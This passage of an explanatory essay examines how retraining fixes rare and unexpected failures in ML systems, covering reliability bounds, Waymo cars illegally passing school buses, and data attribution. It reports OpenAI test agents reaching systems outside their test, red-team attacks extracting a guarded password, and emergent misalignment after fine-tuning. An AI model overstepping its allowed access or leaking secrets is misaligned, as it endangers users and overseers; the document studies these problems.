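To find the worst case, differentiate the contribution with respect to r. The slope is (1 − rt) × e^(−rt), which is zero when r = 1/t. The contribution is then 1/(et), where e is about 2.718. No fault can contribute more than this on average, whatever its rate, so a program that started with N faults has an expected failure rate of at most

N / (et)

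A program that starts with 100 faults will therefore fail, on average, at most about once every 27 hours after 1,000 hours of use, and at most about once every 270 hours after 10,000. Calculating these limits requires knowing how many faults there were at the start, but not how often each one causes a failure.

Bishop and Bloomfield compared the bound with several sets of industrial and experimental data. In an experiment with 31 known faults, most intervals between failures were longer than the bound required, and one fell far short because of a faulty correction. The bound was often too pessimistic, sometimes by a factor of ten. Their later paper, *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction* (2003), showed that the bound can be two or three times tighter for complex programs, because their faults have widely different failure rates and cannot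 all have the worst-case rate.

### Where retraining breaks the bound

The derivation assumes that the mix of inputs stays the same, that programmers detect and correct each fault as soon as it causes a failure, and that removing one fault doesn't affect the others. Bishop and Bloomfield show that the bound can tolerate some violations of these assumptions. If each fault has to cause d failures before anyone diagnoses it, the bound is d times as high. If a correction introduces a new fault, that fault's time in use is counted from the correction, and after enough further use it contributes no more than the fault it replaced.

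Retraining can violate these assumptions much more severely, because it could remove some faults and create others throughout the model. In the worst case, every retraining replaces all the faults with new ones. The t in the formula is then the time since the last retraining, and earlier use provides no evidence about the current faults. Repairs may also be incomplete, as they were for KataGo. Its attackers also changed the mix of inputs by searching for attacks that still worked.

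It is also unclear what N would be. Software engineers estimate the number of faults in a conventional program from its length in lines of code. A neural network has no list of parts that are each right or wrong, and a single cause inside it may produce failures that look unrelated.

Littlewood and Strigini cite evidence that even some large conventional software systems stop becoming more reliable after many fixes, because each new fix becomes as likely to do harm as good.

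### A hundred surprises or a hundred thousand

Philip Koopman, a specialist in autonomous vehicle safety, gives an example in which even perfect repairs may achieve almost nothing. In *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018), he imagines two systems that each meet an unsafe surprise once every million miles. The first has 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once every 100 million miles. The second has 100,000 kinds, each occurring once every 100 billion miles. Developers drive each system for a billion miles and repair every kind of surprise the first time they see it.

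The expected number of miles between surprises follows from the same formula, r × e^(−rt), added up over all the kinds. The bounds in the table are Bishop and Bloomfield's, turned into a minimum distance:

| Miles of testing | 100 kinds: miles per surprise | Bound | 100,000 kinds: miles per surprise | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 million | – | 1 million | – |
| 100 million | 2.7 million | 2.7 million | 1.001 million | 2,700 |
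| 1 billion | 22 billion | 27 million | 1.01 million | 27,000 |
| 100 billion | practically no surprises | 2.7 billion | 2.7 million | 2.7 million |

After a billion miles, each kind of surprise in the first system will have occurred about ten times, so its developers have almost certainly found them all. The second system's developers have found and repaired about 995 kinds, ten times as many as the first system's developers, but roughly 99,000 remain, so the repairs have improved the system by 1%.

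The bound holds for both systems but is useless for the second, because it guarantees only 27,000 miles between surprises, but that system already went a million miles between them before any testing. The second system reaches its bound after 100 billion miles, and even then it is less than three times as safe as it was at the start.

Imperfect repairs make the second system's position worse. Each successful repair removes a surprise that would have occurred once in 100 billion miles. If one retraining in 100 also introduces a surprise that occurs once in 100 million miles, retraining adds, on average, ten times as much risk as it removes, at least until further testing exposes the new surprises.

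Retraining would work better in this example if a repair covered more than the case that prompted it, as it may. Suppose the 100,000 kinds belong to 1,000 families of 100, and repairing one member repairs its whole family. Each family then produces a surprise once every billion miles. After a billion miles of testing, the developers have repaired 63% of the families, and the distance between surprises has risen to 2.7 million miles instead of 1.01 million. How well retraining works against a heavy tail therefore depends on whether it fixes the causes of failures or only the observed cases. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* similarly argues that generalising from observed road data to classes of unusual situations will help, but that a simple process of driving, failing and fixing may never make a car acceptably safe.

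Koopman's two systems are hypothetical, and in his slides he puts a question mark beside the claim that real roads have a heavy tail. A developer has to find out from the failures which system is the closer match.

A model may not learn a rare case even after it appears in the training data. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*, analyse a small neural network trained mostly on common situations with two equally good answers, such as passing an obstacle on the left or the right. The data record only one answer for each example, so the common cases keep changing the parameters at random. If a rare case makes up a fraction p of the data, the network needs a number of training examples proportional to 1/p² to learn it. A case that is ten times rarer therefore takes ten times as many examples to appear but 100 times as many to learn.

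Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua lead Mobileye, which sells driving systems and promotes an alternative to simply collecting more data, so they have an interest in this conclusion. Their model also assumes that cases appear in the training data as often as they naturally occur. A developer who retrains on failures deliberately increases their share of that data, which should reduce the problem for known failures.

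### Estimating what nobody has seen

The Good–Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, offers a way to tell Koopman's systems apart. The chance that the next failure will be of a new kind is roughly

number of kinds recorded exactly once / total number of recorded failures

If a log contains 50 failures, and 30 of them are the only ones of their kind, the next failure has about a 60% chance of being a kind not in the log. Even perfect repairs for every kind in the log would therefore prevent only about 40% of future failures.

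The number of kinds of failure seen exactly once in time t, divided by t, estimates the total rate of failures from kinds that nobody has seen. A kind that occurs at rate r has probability rt × e^(−rt) of occurring exactly once in that time. Dividing by t gives r × e^(−rt), which is the kind's rate multiplied by the probability that it has not yet occurred. This is its expected contribution to the rate of failures from unseen kinds, and adding up these contributions over all kinds gives the total.

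Suppose Koopman's developers drive each system a billion miles and record about 1,000 surprises without repairing anything. In the first system, each kind of surprise appears about ten times and probably none appears just once, so the estimated chance that the next surprise is of a new kind is zero. In the second, about 990 kinds appear once, and the estimate is 99%. Dividing 990 by a billion miles gives one surprise of an unseen kind per 1.01 million miles, the same rate that would remain after a billion miles of repairs.

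The estimate requires a log from a single version of the model. If developers fix each kind of failure when it first appears, no kind can appear twice, and the estimate will always be 100%. The estimate also depends on how they group failures into kinds, because broader groups leave fewer kinds that appear only once. It assumes that future failures come from the same distribution as the recorded ones, and it covers only failures that somebody would notice. Failures of a kind that nobody thought to check for can be common and still be missing from the log.

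### Forecasting from near misses

The rule of three treats each test case as a pass or a fail. A developer who can measure how close the model came to failing gets more information from each test. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so a question about making a poison gas might get a refusal nearly every time but a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure the probability of a harmful answer to each test question, then use the highest probabilities to predict the highest one among far more questions.

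Their forecast assumes a particular pattern in the most dangerous questions. Write the probability as 10^(−k), so that k is about 4 for one in 10,000. Each time the number of questions grows tenfold, the k of the most dangerous one shrinks by a constant factor. For example:

| Number of questions | k of the most dangerous question | Chance of a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | one in a million |
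| 1,000 | 4 | one in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | about one in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | about one in 60 |

In this invented case, the developer measures the first two rows and calculates the others. Jones and colleagues fit the pattern to the ten highest probabilities in the test.

They tried it on Claude models, with questions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 questions to forecast the risk from the most dangerous of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all their forecasts of the most dangerous question, they underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. They also forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer across all the questions, which can be high even if each question is unlikely to produce one. For example, a million questions that each have a one-in-a-million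 chance of a harmful answer give a 63% chance of at least one harmful answer.

A factor of ten is a wide margin, but a passing score on 900 questions would give no warning. However, the largest test of a forecast covered only about 1,000 times as many questions as the evaluation, whereas deployed models handle billions. The evaluation and the simulated deployment also drew their questions from the same source, so nobody was adapting their questions to the model's answers. Above all, the forecast depends on unseen failures being more extreme versions of the near misses, and it cannot predict a behaviour that the developer has not chosen to measure.

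### Making the forecast come true

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested this forecast on real user prompts marked as toxic. They forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models. This can happen when a dangerous kind of prompt is too rare to appear in the test. If one prompt in 100 million is of that kind, a test of a million prompts will probably contain none, while ten billion prompts from users will contain about 100. No method can infer how a model handles such prompts from how it handles common ones if the two are unrelated.

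Schwarzer and Niekum therefore changed the model instead of the forecasting method. During training, they repeatedly split a large collection of prompts into a small test set and a large simulated deployment, used the test set to forecast the worst cases in the simulated deployment, and adjusted the model to make the forecast more accurate.

In the main experiment with language models, the model had to keep a password secret. Specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, so a test of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a simulated deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. On passwords that were not in the training data, the method made the forecast's squared error about 60 times smaller. It also made the worst leaks far less likely.

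A model can become more predictable by becoming more dangerous. Schwarzer and Niekum's main method blocks adjustments that directly raise a prompt's risk score. When they left out this safeguard and split the prompts the same way throughout, the forecast improved, but the highest probability of a leak rose from 0.11 to over 0.5.

The training needs examples of the rare kind of prompt, and the researchers tested only kinds they had trained on. The method assumes that the failures missing from a future test will resemble some that the developer already has. It therefore suits a developer who has one large collection of known attacks and must run many small tests afterwards, but it offers little protection against an attack that nobody has invented yet.

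### Testing the dangerous cases more often

A car can drive billions of miles in simulation without endangering anyone. Koopman considers simulation highly scalable but warns that it "only tests things you have thought of". A simulated road contains a flooded junction only if a programmer included floods, or the rain and drainage that could produce one. Anyone who relies on simulation to find unseen failures therefore assumes that they arise from combinations of things the simulator already represents, and that it represents them accurately.

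Importance sampling makes such tests more efficient. The tester picks dangerous situations more often than they occur in reality and then corrects for having done so. Suppose one trip in 100,000 involves a pedestrian stepping out from behind a lorry at night. A tester simulates 1,000 of these encounters, and the car fails in 20, or 2%. Such encounters therefore cause a failure on

0.02 × 1/100,000 = one trip in 5 million

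Ordinary testing would take about 100 million trips to produce the same 20 failures. But the calculation requires knowing how often the situation really occurs, and the estimate leaves out any situation the tester never picks, however dangerous. Schwarzer and Niekum add that deliberately causing many severe failures may be dangerous, even in a test.

A developer can also appeal to evidence from outside the test, such as a good record with earlier products. Littlewood and Strigini calculate how much this is worth to someone who starts with no opinion about a development method. If all n products made with the method have met their reliability target, the chance that the next one will is

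(n + 1) / (n + 2)

Twenty successes out of twenty give the new product about a 95% chance of meeting its target. That is encouraging for an ordinary product, but a 5% chance of missing it is far too high for an aircraft. The formula also assumes that the new product is similar to the old ones in every way that matters, and Littlewood and Strigini know of no convincing measure of similarity for software. Retraining the request sorter with 17 extra examples lowered its repair rate, so a retrained model can differ from its predecessor in ways that matter even when the two seem very similar.

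Engineers can sometimes avoid the problem by designing systems so that people's safety doesn't depend on one program being very reliable. Littlewood and Strigini report that British nuclear guidelines never assumed a failure rate better than one in 10,000 demands for safety-critical software, so a plant also needed separate protection. If two systems each failed once in 10,000 demands and their failures were independent, they would fail together only once in 100 million demands. Experiments with separately written programs have found a smaller benefit, because inputs that are hard for one program tend to be hard for the other.

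Koopman proposes a similar arrangement for vehicles, in which a learned model chooses the actions and a simple conventional program blocks any that would be unsafe. Developers can test the simple program by established methods, and they don't have to repeat those tests when they retrain the model. The arrangement works for a speed limit, which a few lines of code can enforce. It is much harder to apply to perception, because a program that stops the car from hitting pedestrians has to locate them first. Koopman's chart of validation methods has only three question marks for perception.

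## Unexpected failures and how they come to be noticed

The arithmetic of rare failures assumes that somebody recognises a failure when it happens. To find a rare failure, a developer mainly needs more cases. To find an unexpected one, somebody has to check for something that was on nobody's list. A failure can be rare, unexpected, both or neither:

| | Somebody had listed it | Nobody had listed it |
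|---|---|---|
| Rare | A language model that nearly always refuses to explain how to make a poison gas explains it once in 10,000 attempts | A Go program that beats every human lets an opponent capture a large ring of its stones |
| Common | A face detector reports a face in a picture of a tree | A pneumonia model rates asthmatics as low-risk |

A bigger test helps with the poison-gas question but not with the asthma pattern, because more records from the same hospitals would have the same gap. Once somebody has described a failure, developers can test for it, as KataGo's developers did with the ring attack.

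### Failures that never reach the training data

Retraining corrects only the failures that someone notices. A silent failure produces no crash, error message or complaint. If a translation program drops the word "not" from a contract, the translation may read well to someone who cannot read the original.

Other failures are never logged because nobody learns the right answer. A bank finds out when a borrower defaults, but not when its model rejects someone who would have repaid. Retraining on the bank's records can therefore correct the model where it approved loans too freely, but can't correct excessive caution unless the bank lends to some of the people the model rejects.

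Developers can also misjudge their progress if they measure it by a log of noticed failures. Suppose a model has two faults. The first causes 100 failures a month, of which users notice 1%. The second causes ten, of which users notice half. Each month the log will contain about one failure from the first fault and five from the second, so the developers will probably correct the second. If they do, the log will shrink by 83%, from six entries a month to one, while the true number of failures will fall by only 9%, from 110 to 100.

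Reviewing a random sample of answers, whether or not anyone complained about them, avoids this bias. A reviewer who checked 3,000 answers would have about a 95% chance of seeing the first fault at least once, but she would still have to recognise it.

### Driverless taxis and school buses

In 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis repeatedly failed to wait for American school buses that were letting children on or off. These buses flash red lights and swing out a stop sign on an arm, and drivers generally have to wait until the arm folds back.

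On 22 September, a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street next to a stopped school bus. It stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, near students who were getting off, and past the extended stop arm. A local television station broadcast video of a Waymo car driving around a school bus, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation on 17 October. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the document that opened the investigation, lists one incident, which the agency had learned of from the media. Waymo's system had by then driven more than 100 million miles and was adding about two million a week, so the agency thought there had very likely been others.

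The news from Georgia led the school district in Austin, Texas, to look through its own bus-camera recordings. Its bus drivers had not reported any Waymo cars, an assistant police chief said in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. The district had put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Software picks out possible violations, the camera company's staff filter them, and the district's police decide whether to fine the vehicle's owner.

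The recordings showed 19 violations by Waymo cars between 19 August and 14 November. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), written by the district's lawyer, describes one in which a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Nobody had installed the cameras to study driverless cars, and a city without them might have had just as many violations without anyone counting them.

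### The remedy of November 2025

Waymo explained the failure in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars have features that keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A software release dated 20 August, which reached most cars in mid-September, changed how the system predicts other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus, and drove on to clear the road. By Waymo's account, the features had not caused this behaviour before the release, so the failure was a regression in a situation that the cars met every school day.

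Waymo's engineers identified the cause in October while investigating a rise in the number of cars passing buses. The company tested a correction and installed it on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November, without waiting for the next regular release. On 10 December it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software.

The Austin district objected on 20 November that five of the 19 violations had happened after Waymo assured it on 5 November that updates were in place. All 19 happened before the last cars received the updates, which makes the five weaker evidence that the remedy failed. The district also asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road for about eight hours on school days. On 24 November, the head of NHTSA's defects office emailed the company to ask whether it would comply (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo declined, saying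 it believed its recent fixes were sufficient (Axios, 2025, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*).

In early December, the district lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses of different makes. Waymo tested two cars there for four hours, and later described the session as collecting data on "various light patterns and conditions". The district's transport director said that two or three more violations followed. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* dates the latest four violations, which brought the total to 24, to 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, all well after the remedy was complete.

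### Signs of more than one cause

The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes the violation of 12 January. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The investigation is unfinished, but a correction that stops cars from moving out of a bus's way would not have prevented this.

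Earlier violations also suggest that the recall covered only part of the problem. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault it described, all from 25 September onwards, so at least seven of Austin's first 19 violations were not among them. The district's recordings begin on the first day of school, about a month before most cars had the release that Waymo blamed. The district's transport director said that some cars did not stop at all, whereas the recall describes cars that stopped or were stopping and then moved off. The remedy may have removed one cause and left others, but Waymo has not published an analysis that would show whether it did.

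### The regulator's query

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall's remedy was adequate, covering 2,895 vehicles. The agency's filing states that "a majority" of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). The agency will also look for the causes of the later incidents. It has not found that the remedy failed, but the query could lead it to demand another recall.

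Most incidents could have come after the remedy even if it had helped, because the later period may have been longer or included more driving. People were also more likely to report a Waymo car after the publicity. In Austin, the rate seems to have fallen. The district recorded 19 violations in about 12 weeks up to 14 November, or 1.5 a week, and five in the next nine weeks or so, about 0.6 a week. Those later weeks included school holidays, so the real improvement was smaller. Since most of the violations in Austin's January total came before the remedy, NHTSA must have counted many incidents that are not in that total, but the agency keeps its own totals confidential.

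Waymo says it has "received no citations since March 2026", in a statement printed in The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. If true, this is good evidence of improvement, at least in Austin. At 0.6 violations a week, we would expect about 12 in the roughly 20 weeks of school since the end of March. But this assumes that the cars met Austin's buses as often as before and that the police were still issuing fines. A lack of citations would be much weaker evidence in a city without bus cameras. It also wouldn't show that the November remedy worked, because Waymo may have changed the software again over the winter.

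The public documents omit the number of stopped school buses the cars met, which NHTSA requested in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), and the kind of correction Waymo made. Both would help to judge the case. Waymo called the correction "software changes", which could mean that it retrained a model, adjusted the priority given to clearing the road, or added a rule by hand. The case is therefore a poor test of retraining itself but a better one of the steps around it, since an update introduced the fault, a correction passed the company's validation, and violations continued.

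### Comparisons with human drivers

Both sides compare Waymo's cars with human drivers. The company reports that its cars have 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the cities where it operates, and 92% fewer that injure pedestrians. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that two independent analyses support the claim that its cars are safer. Waymo's chief safety officer said that its cars encounter school buses thousands of times a week, that none of the incidents in question involved a collision, and that he was confident the cars did better than people. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) cites an estimate that American drivers pass school buses illegally 42 million times a year. In Austin on 12 January, five other vehicles passed the same bus that a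 Waymo car did.

The district accepts that Waymo's 24 violations are few compared with the more than 7,000 it has recorded for all vehicles. But it argues that people learn from a violation, since about 98% of those who received one in the first semester did not receive a second, while Waymo kept getting more.

Neither comparison is fair, because Waymo's crash figures mostly cover other kinds of driving, and the 42 million violations are hard to interpret without knowing how many stopped buses people met. The district treats Waymo's whole fleet as one driver, although its cars meet far more buses than any one person does. The district's figure that 98% of drivers avoid a second violation may not show learning either. If an average driver had a 2% chance of getting a violation in a semester, 98% would avoid a second one even if the first had taught them nothing. It would be more useful to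 compare violations per stopped bus for Waymo's cars and for other traffic on the same streets.

Still, the district is right that a single software update can correct Waymo's entire fleet, whereas thousands of motorists each have to learn separately. This is one of the main advantages claimed for driverless cars, but correcting how Waymo's cars behave around school buses took months, and the problem may not be fixed.

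### Looking for failures before release

Developers can search for failures instead of waiting for them to happen on the road. They can pay people to break the system, train another model to break it, or test combinations of conditions. Ten conditions with five possible values each give 5^10, or nearly ten million, combinations, which is too many to stage with real buses. But many faults depend on only two conditions at once, and a few dozen well-chosen tests can include every pair of values. Such a test could have caught the fault in Waymo's recall by pairing "a school bus is stopped" with "the car seems to be blocking a priority vehicle", but only if somebody had put the second condition on the list.

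In *Position* (2026), Chang, Shen and colleagues at the chip maker NVIDIA argue that developers should plan this list in advance. They propose a "test space", a map of all the conditions in which a system has to work. Developers would draw it up from written requirements, such as driving handbooks, before looking at any failures. When a failure occurred, they would locate it on the map and correct the whole region around it.

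Their mathematical argument compares two developers. A model cannot yet handle M situations, and one situation, chosen at random, comes up in each round. The first developer tries to repair only that situation and succeeds with probability p. When s situations are left, the chance that a round removes one is s × p / M, so the average wait is M / (s × p) rounds. Adding up the waits from the first repair to the last gives

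(M / p) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/M)

The second developer sorts the situations into K equal groups and tries to repair a whole group whenever one member fails. This succeeds with a lower probability q, and the average total is

(K / q) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K)

With 1,000 situations, the formulas give these results:

| Method | Chance that a repair works | Average rounds until all are repaired |
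|---|---|---|
| One situation at a time | 50% | 15,000 |
| Groups of ten | 25% | 2,100 |
| Groups of ten | 5% | 10,400 |
| Groups of ten | 2% | 25,900 |

The first developer spends an average of 2,000 rounds on the last situation alone. Group repairs are faster if they work more than about 3.5% of the time.

The paper's title tells developers to stop patching reactively, but the proof supports a narrower claim. Both developers in the proof wait for an error before acting. The second does better by also repairing related situations that have not yet come up, as in the families of surprises that made Koopman's heavy-tailed system manageable. The proof also assumes that the developer knows the right groups and that repairs never break anything else. Chang and colleagues' list of open problems includes how to discover the conditions and how to match failures to them.

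Their main example is similarly uncertain. In 2023, a Tesla hit a parked fire truck in a fatal crash, and in 2025 another failed to stop for a school bus in a demonstration and hit child-sized dummies. Chang and colleagues think Tesla corrected the first failure too narrowly, and that a repair covering all public service vehicles would have prevented the second. But they infer the narrow correction from the lack of later reports about fire trucks.

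Waymo's recall shows how such a group can be misleading. Waymo's software treated school buses like other priority vehicles and tried to keep out of their way. This is sensible around a city bus trying to pull out, but a car facing a school bus with its stop arm out has to stay where it is. A developer who corrected the whole group at once could easily have taught the cars the wrong response to school buses.

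Chang and colleagues accept that urgent failures need an immediate patch. They also think that correcting errors as they appear may be enough when the possible errors are few, when they have little in common, or when fixing them as a group is far harder than fixing them one at a time.

### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

Developers could also try to detect inputs that a system may handle badly. They can measure how far an input lies from the training examples, or train several networks and check whether they disagree on it. If the distance or disagreement exceeds a threshold, the system raises an alarm instead of acting on its output.

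False alarms limit how sensitive such a detector can be. Suppose one input in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and the detector flags 95% of these but also 1% of ordinary inputs. Out of a million inputs, it will correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 9,999, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is genuine. People who answer the alarms may soon stop taking them seriously. Raising the threshold for an alarm reduces false alarms but makes the detector miss more unfamiliar inputs.

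A more basic problem is that models also fail on familiar inputs. Asthmatics were an ordinary part of the pneumonia data, and stopped school buses are a common sight. KataGo's confidence stayed high while its ring of stones was in danger. A detector of unfamiliar inputs might not have flagged any of these cases.

### Falling back on a safe state or a person

When a system raises an alarm, it needs a safe fallback. A diagnostic model can pass the scan to a radiologist, and a car can slow down, stop or ask for help. Stopping is safe behind a school bus but dangerous on a railway crossing, and a program that controls an aircraft in flight has no equivalent of stopping.

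The violation of 12 January shows how human help can fail. The car did most of what a cautious designer would want by stopping and asking about the right thing, but the remote worker gave the wrong answer and the car acted on it. A safer design might require the car to wait until the stop arms fold back, whatever the worker says, though this would cause some delay when the car has mistaken something else for a bus. If a developer stored the worker's "no" as the correct label for that scene, retraining would teach the next version to ignore a working stop signal.

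Fallbacks also depend on the system detecting that it needs one. The cars in the recall kept driving because their software had calculated that this was the correct action, so it did not request help.

### Stopping work on the system

A developer can respond to an unexpected failure by pausing work until people understand the failure better. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing reached computer systems outside the test. The company paused part of its training for two weeks that summer. The Associated Press reported that in September, after further incidents, OpenAI paused training of its latest models and said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. OpenAI then proposed that frontier training runs, which produce the most capable models, should continue only with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to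 go ahead.

A pause limits the harm from failures that nobody has found yet, which retraining on known failures cannot do. It is also expensive, and a company with competitors will be under pressure to end it early. A safety case helps outsiders judge whether work should resume, because the developer has to write down its assumptions and reviewers can look for gaps. But reviewers can miss the same things as developers. With a safety case for Waymo's August release, both might have seen good evidence that the cars stopped for school buses and not asked whether they would stay stopped.

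## What knowledge of the cause adds to correction

Waymo's engineers identified a cause before they corrected the cars, but the violations continued, so knowing a cause does not guarantee a repair. Knowing the cause may still help a developer decide which training examples to change, whether retraining is likely to work, or what to keep unchanged inside the model during retraining. Developers can look for the cause in the training data, in the abilities the model lacks, or in its internal computation.

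### Tracing a failure to training examples

The direct way to find out whether a training example caused a failure is to remove it, retrain the model, and see whether the failure disappears. Testing each of a million examples this way would take a million retrainings, so researchers use approximations. The best known are influence functions, which use gradients of the loss to estimate how an output would change if an example had been left out of training. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) cites several studies that found influence functions fragile, numerically unstable and inaccurate on larger networks.

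Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, look for the training examples that encouraged a given output. They briefly train the model towards that output and, separately, away from it, and measure how the loss on each training example changes. If the loss on an example falls when the model moves towards the output and rises when it moves away, that example probably encouraged the output.

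The toy request sorter shows the idea. It adds a to the score if a request contains "how long" and b if it contains "flight", and a negative score means "time". Suppose a is −0.8 and b is 0, so the model wrongly labels "How long is the flight?" as "time". One training step towards that wrong answer, or one away from it, changes the losses on three training examples as follows (with squared error, a target of −1 for the wrong answer, and a step size of 0.25):

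| Training example | Right score | Loss before | After a step towards the mistake | After a step away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "How long until noon?" | −1 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| "Is the flight late?" | +1 | 1.00 | 1.21 | 0.81 |
| "What time is it?" | −1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The noon question supports the mistake, the flight question opposes it, and the last question has no connection with it.

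Deleting the noon question would be a bad repair, though, because its label is correct. The training data lack questions about how long flights take, and no method can trace a failure to a missing example. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) likewise argues that the examples that most influenced a large language model need not be the ones it should see next, and that tracing instead adds an explanation. Tracing leads more directly to a repair when the cause is a wrong label, as with the weather request labelled as a question about a bank card.

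The amount of computation depends on how many examples the developer has to check. Computing the loss on an example takes about a third of the computation of training on it, so running both altered models over the whole training set takes roughly two-thirds as much as training on it once. That is practical for a request sorter, but for a large language model the developer would first have to narrow down the candidates. Other methods store a gradient for every example, which *Where Did It Go Wrong?* says takes a prohibitive amount of memory and computation.

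Berdoz and colleagues report that their method beats earlier ones on measures of influence, which is a modest claim if the earlier ones were unreliable. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that relying on one type of method may give an incomplete picture, and that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports their claim about the data. A developer can test whether the traced examples caused a failure by retraining once without any of them.

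### Which ability is missing

A model may fail at a mathematics problem because it never finds the right idea or because it cannot carry the idea out. *The Missing Primitive* (Xing, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this difference predicts how well retraining works.

They call the observation that makes a problem solvable its primitive. For example, one problem is whether 31 dominoes can cover a chessboard with two opposite corners removed. The primitive is that every domino covers one black and one white square, while the missing corners have the same colour. Anyone who sees this can finish the proof by counting the squares of each colour.

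The researchers took 182 problems from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions. A language model drafted the key idea for each problem with the solution in hand, and three people with graduate training in mathematics reviewed the drafts. The researchers then gave 12 language models four tasks:

- solve the problem unaided;
- state the key idea after seeing only the problem;
- state the key idea after seeing a complete solution;
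- solve the problem with the key idea supplied.

Supplying the idea raised every model's accuracy by 18 to 30 percentage points. Qwen3.6-27B could state the idea for only 25% of the problems. It solved 53% unaided and 79% with the idea.

Part of that gain may come from hints, since someone who writes down the key idea after reading the solution may give away more than the idea. Another comparison avoids this by using help from a stronger model that had seen only the problem. That model's step-by-step plans raised Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy by 3 points, and its statements of the key idea raised it by 12.

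Xing and colleagues next retrained three Qwen models of different sizes on 709 problems from doctoral examinations, each with a proof written by a person. They used ordinary fine-tuning and also self-distillation, in which the model learns to match the next-word probabilities of a copy of itself that can see the proof. Before retraining, the three models had failed 341 times on the 182 problems. In 294 of these cases the model had also failed to state the key idea, and exactly half of the 294 became solvable once it had the idea:

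| Before retraining | Failures | Repaired by fine-tuning | Repaired by self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model could solve the problem if given the idea | 147 | 30 (20.4%) | 31 (21.1%) |
| The model could not solve it even then | 147 | 10 (6.8%) | 12 (8.2%) |

A simple calculation suggests why the diagnosis predicts the result. Suppose a model finds the key idea on 10% of its attempts. If it can carry the idea out 80% of the time, it solves the problem on 8% of attempts, and training that doubles its chance of finding the idea raises this to 16%. If it can carry the idea out only 10% of the time, the same training raises its success rate from 1% to 2%. It also needs to get better at carrying the idea out, and a few hundred proofs may not be enough to teach it that.

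The repair rates again leave out the many correct answers that fine-tuning broke. From the accuracies that Xing and colleagues report, the three models together gave 205 correct answers before fine-tuning and 193 after it. Since fine-tuning repaired at least 40 failures, it must have broken at least 52 of the 205 correct answers, about a quarter. Some of these changes are probably due to chance, because a model may solve a borderline problem on one attempt and fail on the next. Problems that a model can solve with a hint are presumably closer to the borderline, so rerunning the models without fine-tuning might also "repair" more of them than of the other problems. The difference between 20.4% and 6.8% would be more convincing alongside the rates from such a rerun.

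The researchers used the diagnosis to design a better training method. In their version of self-distillation, the copy sees the key idea instead of the full proof, and a cap limits how strongly training can discourage choices the model already favours. Accuracy on the 182 problems rose by 4.9, 5.5 and 1.1 points for the small, medium and large models, while ordinary fine-tuning had changed it by −1.1, −6.0 and +0.5 points. The large model's gain amounts to two problems, and the researchers used a single random seed. The large model also became no better at stating the key ideas, so it is unclear what it had learned.

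To make this diagnosis, the researchers had to understand the subject well enough to know why each problem can be solved, but they did not have to look inside a model. The same kind of test could help with Waymo's cars. If engineers told the software that it was facing a school bus with its stop arm out and the car still drove on, retraining it to recognise buses would not fix the problem.

### Locating a feature and testing it

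Each layer of a language model represents the text so far as a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. Researchers look inside the model by reading these activations, but the individual numbers rarely mean anything to a person. So they train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite each list as a sum of a few patterns from a dictionary of tens of thousands. These patterns are called features, and people can often recognise what makes one active.

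Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, used features to guide retraining. They studied emergent misalignment, in which a model that learns one narrow kind of bad behaviour also behaves badly elsewhere. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,900 examples of incorrect financial advice. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers to about 40% of test questions on other subjects, while the original gave none.

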